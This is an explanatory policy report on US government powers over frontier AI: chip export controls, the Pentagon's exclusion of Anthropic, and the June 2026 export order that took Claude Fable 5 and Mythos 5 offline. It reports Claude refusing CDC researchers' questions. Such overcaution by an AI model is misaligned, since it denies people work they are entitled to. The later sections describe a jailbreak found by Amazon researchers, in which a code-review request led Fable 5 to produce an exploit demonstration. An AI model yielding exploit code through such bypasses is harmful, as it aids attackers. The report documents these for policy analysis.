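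None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11. Nvidia later delivered a fraction of its authorized H200s and then stopped, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). The approvals therefore show how much the executive was willing to allow, not how much computing power China gained. The public learned of the approvals on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to release the normally confidential records. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low".

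### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers.

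BIS moved against this practice with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, put it into force three days later and will accept comments until January 19, 2027. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. That limit is low:

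12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than a frontier developer would need. Data centers that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a job among them.

The duties still apply after the chips are exported, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center in Malaysia starts renting more computing power to a Chinese company than the limit allows, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a violation if its customer cannot or will not provide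 enough information. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it.

Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient is American-owned. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, although an export-control order had taken two models offline in June.

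A court might not uphold all of this. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Both facts could help a company argue that the current statute does not give BIS that authority. BIS can answer that the new rule licenses the chips and their use, which the statute covers. Its claim that many past rentals were also illegal may be harder to defend. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

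### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Controls on sales and rentals achieve little if buyers can smuggle chips. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

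The case became a political scandal in autumn 2026. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with her. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. On November 23, about a year after the case had moved to the Justice Department, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List of foreign firms that face special licensing requirements. The delay is evidence of slow enforcement, but not of how many chips reached China.

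### Whether the controls slow Chinese projects

The case for controls is that Chinese developers would train stronger models if they had more American chips. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Nvidia and AMD sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips in less than six months, and Chinese companies rented computing capacity abroad, which suggests that Chinese-made chips did not meet the demand. This evidence does not show how much faster Chinese projects would have gone with unrestricted supply, and the rentals also show that the controls had gaps.

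Opponents reply that restrictions give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing figures that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way.

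Huawei's growth fits his argument but does not prove it, because demand for AI chips was rising almost everywhere and China's government had its own reasons to favor domestic suppliers. The number of chips is also a poor measure of how well they perform. Still, a Chinese developer that cannot rely on American supply has an obvious reason to help Huawei improve.

Controls could slow Chinese developers for several years but help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. People who expect the most important advances in AI soon have reason to value the early delay, while those who expect a long competition have more reason to worry about losing the market. Controls on chipmaking machines could also affect this tradeoff, because Chinese factories still buy many of them abroad. ASML, which makes such machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

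### What Congress is trying to take back

The executive branch loosened chip sales in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November without a vote in Congress. Several bills would write parts of the policy into law.

Mast's original version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review individual licenses. Commerce would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain sales, and Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff. The procedure follows the one for major arms sales. An important weakness is that a president who wants the sale can veto the resolution.

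The later Senate version goes further by banning the sale of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern. In July, senators shortened the proposed ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026). Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised November text as permanent, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports a minimum of 18 months. Trump has said China should not get Blackwells, so the ban would mainly prevent him or a successor from allowing the sales while it lasts. It would not by itself end H200 licensing.

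The bill also covers remote access through overseas data centers, which would give part of the November rule a stronger legal basis. The White House added provisions on this, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed but the Senate has not, would let Commerce require licenses for remote use that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

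To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The chip industry's trade association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on November 30, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its location-tracking software.

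The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. American officials would first ask allies to impose restrictions, and the administration would then extend US controls to foreign manufacturers. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies such as ASML could still do this work with US permission.

Supporters want to pass these measures as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the Senate's defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The act would have given American customers priority for AI chips. Weeks later, BIS adopted a milder form of this priority rule by requiring H200 exporters to show that American orders would not suffer.

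The 2026 attempt has gone further. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the final defense bill, Eastland reports. Lawmakers had also circulated language from a fourth measure, the BLADE Act, but it was not among those he cleared. As of December 4, Congress had not voted on the final bill. Trump has not endorsed the chip measures, but he wants the military spending. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything attached to it.

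## Procurement, blacklisting and emergency powers of the executive

Export controls mostly affect companies abroad. When the government buys from an American developer, officials can set terms and drop the company if it refuses them. They can also invoke statutes that Congress wrote for emergencies, such as the Defense Production Act. In early 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and threatened to use that act against it.

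### The government as a customer

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but defense contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military, so a vendor that loses the Pentagon's business can lose theirs too.

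AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy that forbids certain applications. An "all lawful uses" clause overrides that policy, so the government can use the model for anything the law allows. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. The administration also proposed terms that would give it free use of all the AI tools it buys, but had not adopted them as of mid-2026, according to Mondaq.

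An agency that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from someone else. It can also suspend or debar a vendor from federal contracts, usually after giving notice and a chance to respond. Excluding a company as a "supply chain risk" is faster and more drastic. Congress created this power mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Officials can use it to ban a product from contractors' work as well as the government's own.

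### The contract dispute

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

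On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

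The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo on its risks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

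### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
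| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: court suspends the designation | April 8: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

In the San Francisco case, the government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they use it, and Judge Rita Lin noted that many other technology vendors could attempt the same thing.

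Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the 2010 statute covers covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had disagreed openly about contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not considered less drastic measures, even though the statute required him to. Lin found that he and Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own vendors, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using Claude.

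The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September a majority of the court upheld the designation under the broader wording of the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. In his reasoning, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior with each new version it trains, and the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely, so Anthropic's ability to restrict future versions was a sufficient risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

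According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had raised objections about a military operation. Lin gave the same incidents much less weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

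Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she thought "manipulation" should mean something similarly deceptive. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. The objection is serious because the majority's reading could cover almost any AI vendor that trains its model to refuse some requests. The majority's best answer is that a model that refuses a task can harm soldiers, whatever its developer intended.

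The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason. The evidence for Lin's view includes Michael's memo, which complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press, and Hegseth's attack on the company's "rhetoric". The contract term was in dispute from the start, and Hegseth set a deadline for accepting it, which supports Katsas's view.

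Legal commentators are divided too. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calls the designation "legally dubious" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

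### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon can still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The ban applies contract by contract, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A company that builds software for the military may therefore use Claude in unrelated business, though it should be able to document the separation. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

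On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

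The designation did not stop Anthropic from raising money. It went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion, and a day later Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The company's success is weak evidence of what the original measures would have done, because Lin had suspended most of them within a month. Anthropic had told her the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

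### The Defense Production Act

The best-known power in the Defense Production Act lets the president issue "rated" government orders, which a company must generally accept and fill before its other orders. In March 2020 Trump used this power to have General Motors make ventilators. An administration could also use it to obtain chips or computing time ahead of commercial customers.

Carrying out Hegseth's threat would have tested whether the priority power also lets the government dictate how it may use a product. The argument for a broad reading is that the act covers services as well as goods, and that a right to buy a model is of little use if the seller can forbid its military use. The argument against is that the act is meant to get the government's orders filled first, not to change what the company sells. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer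 won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a product the supplier doesn't provide.

Anthropic could have relied on both exceptions. Its case would have been stronger against a demand to retrain Claude to perform tasks it refused than against a demand to lift restrictions that existed only in the contract, since lifting those would not have required a different model. No court has decided the point, because Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead.

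The act also lets the government demand information from companies, a power that officials have mostly used to survey industries important to defense. Biden's 2023 order used it to make companies tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs they were still planning. They also had to report how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23.

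Biden's order covered large computing clusters as well, starting at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would reach the threshold for reporting a training run in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter on large training runs and computing clusters they had or expected to have within six months. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The first model that Epoch AI places above the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations came out a month later.

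Supporters of the order could argue that officials can't judge the country's defense capacity without knowing who is building models with military uses. Critics thought Biden had stretched a power meant for industrial surveys into continuing oversight of commercial software. The order was revoked before any court ruled on whether he had. A future president could try the same approach, but the government would probably have to defend it in court if a company refused to report.

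### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US economic sanctions. Once a president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use the act to block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Biden's 2023 order used these powers to tell the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when the order ended.

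Since 1988, IEEPA has barred presidents from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Congress later extended this exemption to any format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

It is unsettled whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers AI models. Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether IEEPA could have supported the restrictions in the export-control order of June 2026. It notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which favors a broad reading of IEEPA, but suggests that a model and its answers may count as informational materials. It concludes that IEEPA would be an even weaker basis for the restrictions than export law. The government could reply that the exemption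 protects expression, while model weights are working software.

The exemption matters less when a foreign developer rents American computers for training, because computing time looks more like an ordinary service than a book or a film. A president could use sanctions to cut off such a customer in the middle of a training run. Sanctions would be much harder to apply to an American company training its own model on its own computers, though government lawyers might argue that foreign nationals have an interest in it through their investments.

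### What these powers can do to a training run

None of these powers clearly lets officials order an American company to stop a training run, but they could make it harder for the company to get computing power. Amazon, for example, holds military contracts and supplies computers that Anthropic was using for training. If Amazon had literally obeyed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, Anthropic could have lost those computers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

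The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower, so Amazon can keep hosting Anthropic's training as long as it doesn't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon. The designation could still influence how developers train later models, because a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to avoid training its models to refuse military tasks, or to make a separate version for the government.

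A priority order under the Defense Production Act could slow a run by taking chips away from it. In the earlier example, if the government claimed half the chips from the start, a run planned for 100 days would take 200. But officials would need a genuine defense use for the chips, and a court might object if officials left them idle just to delay the developer. The developer could also rent replacements.

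Reporting requirements don't slow a training run, but they can give officials time to use some other power. The 2023 order also covered planned runs because a company could start and finish a short run between two quarterly reports. Even with enough warning, officials would lack a clear power to stop the run. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set the standards and the procedure.

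## The export-control order that took two models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market three days after Anthropic released them. It used a power that Congress had written for exports, and it needed no new statute, public rule or court order.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different protections, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released both on June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. US officials had helped test Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release, according to a company source cited in Axios' *Anthropic's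 Fable 5 scramble* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

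Officials spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which summarizes reporting by Politico. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part. A source at Anthropic described a more abrupt demand in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said an official called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

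Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Developers' automated tasks stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

### Why a rule about foreigners removed access for everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not order the company to shut the models down for Americans. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even one living in the United States. Companies incorporated abroad also count.

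The order took effect at once and carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, because an address suggests a user's location rather than citizenship, and a single American business account may serve engineers from several countries.

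In theory Anthropic could have applied for licenses through the Commerce Department's website. But an ordinary application can take up to 90 days, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Chip exporters deal with far fewer buyers and usually know who they are.

The order also covered close allies of the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

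### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had led the administration's AI policy, publicly gave the government's account. He wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

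Lutnick's letter emphasized a different risk. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The press also reported that officials were concerned about unauthorized Chinese access and about a Glasswing partner with ties to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A software fix can close a jailbreak, but it does nothing about a partner that should not have received the less protected model.

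Anthropic gave its account on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

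On June 30 Anthropic published more detail, adding that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question. The company ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's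 own testing body, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own technical case.

Officials did not have all this evidence on June 12. They had a report of a bypass in a three-day-old model that, without its safeguards, was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the technique. That worry would more easily justify asking for time to investigate than imposing a worldwide license requirement.

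The two sides also agree on more about the alleged refusal than their statements suggest. Anthropic kept the models online after officials asked it to remove them. It says it asked what the threat was so that it could fix the problem. Amazon had already told Anthropic about its jailbreak, so Anthropic probably knew of the technique, but it may not have known that officials meant the same one.

### The legal theory

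Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the same statute that supports the controls on chips. Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used this provision against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The section also describes an interagency process and public notice for identifying such technologies, and critics asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

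Lutnick used an "is informed" letter under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations to apply the control to one company immediately. That rule lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

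The breadth of this letter was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for turning a rule about specific countries into a license requirement for every foreigner. The government could answer that a Chinese agency might get around a narrower order by opening an account through a front company in a friendly country.

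Commerce also had to show that the models were something it could control. The regulations cover "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use certain other items. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit this category best because they are the technology itself. But the letter named the models themselves, and according to Mayer Brown it did not identify the other items they were supposedly required for.

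The "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's California office opens a file containing controlled weights, Anthropic has exported them to Canada under the rule.

An ordinary customer never receives such a file. The customer sends a prompt over the internet to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. The hardest part of the government's case is showing that this counts as a "release", and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably does not. BIS, Commerce's export bureau, explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is potential access to it.

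The bureau advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and this advice was still on its website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by then, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

The government's best reply involves distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. If foreign users can copy part of what a model has learned, giving them access starts to resemble a transfer of technology.

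Harvard Law Review's essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Engineers can sometimes work backward from object code to the readable source code, yet the regulations exclude it from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn every chat into an export. This argument is strong as a reading of the regulations but weaker as a description of the risk, because a rival that distills a model doesn't need to recover the original weights to gain useful abilities.

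Rozenshtein also considers whether individual answers might count as controlled technology. If a model explained how to build a hacking tool that was under export control, the answer might be information necessary to develop the tool, and the company would clearly have released that answer to the user. But Lutnick put the license requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers. To justify cutting off every foreigner in advance, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

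Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with the letter's text available, calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Both still treat access to the weights as the easier case for the government, and both question whether the law covers remote use. The order's legal basis was therefore stronger for the restrictions that affected a few Anthropic employees than for those that affected the public.

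### The terms for restoring access

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington, and daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

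| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The general public | Approved US organizations, with talks on admitting more partners |

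The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could examine a list of 100 institutions but not the general public. It makes less sense given that the dispute began over a jailbreak in Fable 5.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The settlement therefore left users with a somewhat less useful product, although Anthropic maintained that the original flaw had exposed only routine defensive work.

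Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented a customer that had sued over the order, so it was not neutral. These omissions still matter because Anthropic cannot know in advance what would count as a breach.

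Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing and research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so part of the list continued existing work.

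### Congress and the Legion case

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, and who in the administration would decide when access could return. They also asked how Commerce had met the notice requirements in section 4817, or why it thought it could skip them.

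At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that other departments, which review ordinary license applications, had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He would not confirm that Jassy's warning had started the process. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), and he attributed the risk assessment to the government's own work, citing CAISI.

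A customer, rather than Anthropic, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, used Fable 5 to develop its drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23, the company filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, asking a judge to set the order aside.

Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also invoked the legal protection for "informational materials". The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying that AI was advancing too quickly for Legion ever to catch up.

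Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the court never decided whether remote use of a model is an export. A challenge to a future order could end the same way, since the government can lift its controls before a judge rules. The company with the most at stake may also prefer to negotiate. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation, and while Legion's case was pending, Anthropic publicly thanked the administration for working on a solution.

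### Speed, secrecy and the missing standard

The order shows that a US administration can remove a frontier model from the market in one evening. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the shutdown. This speed would be valuable in a real emergency, but a mistaken order takes effect just as fast, and this one took 18 days to undo.

Secrecy made mistakes harder to catch. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one from Anthropic and the press. Legion and other customers received no warning and had no chance to respond. Officials have a good reason to keep the details of an unfixed vulnerability private, but they could have published the legal basis and the conditions for lifting the order without helping an attacker.

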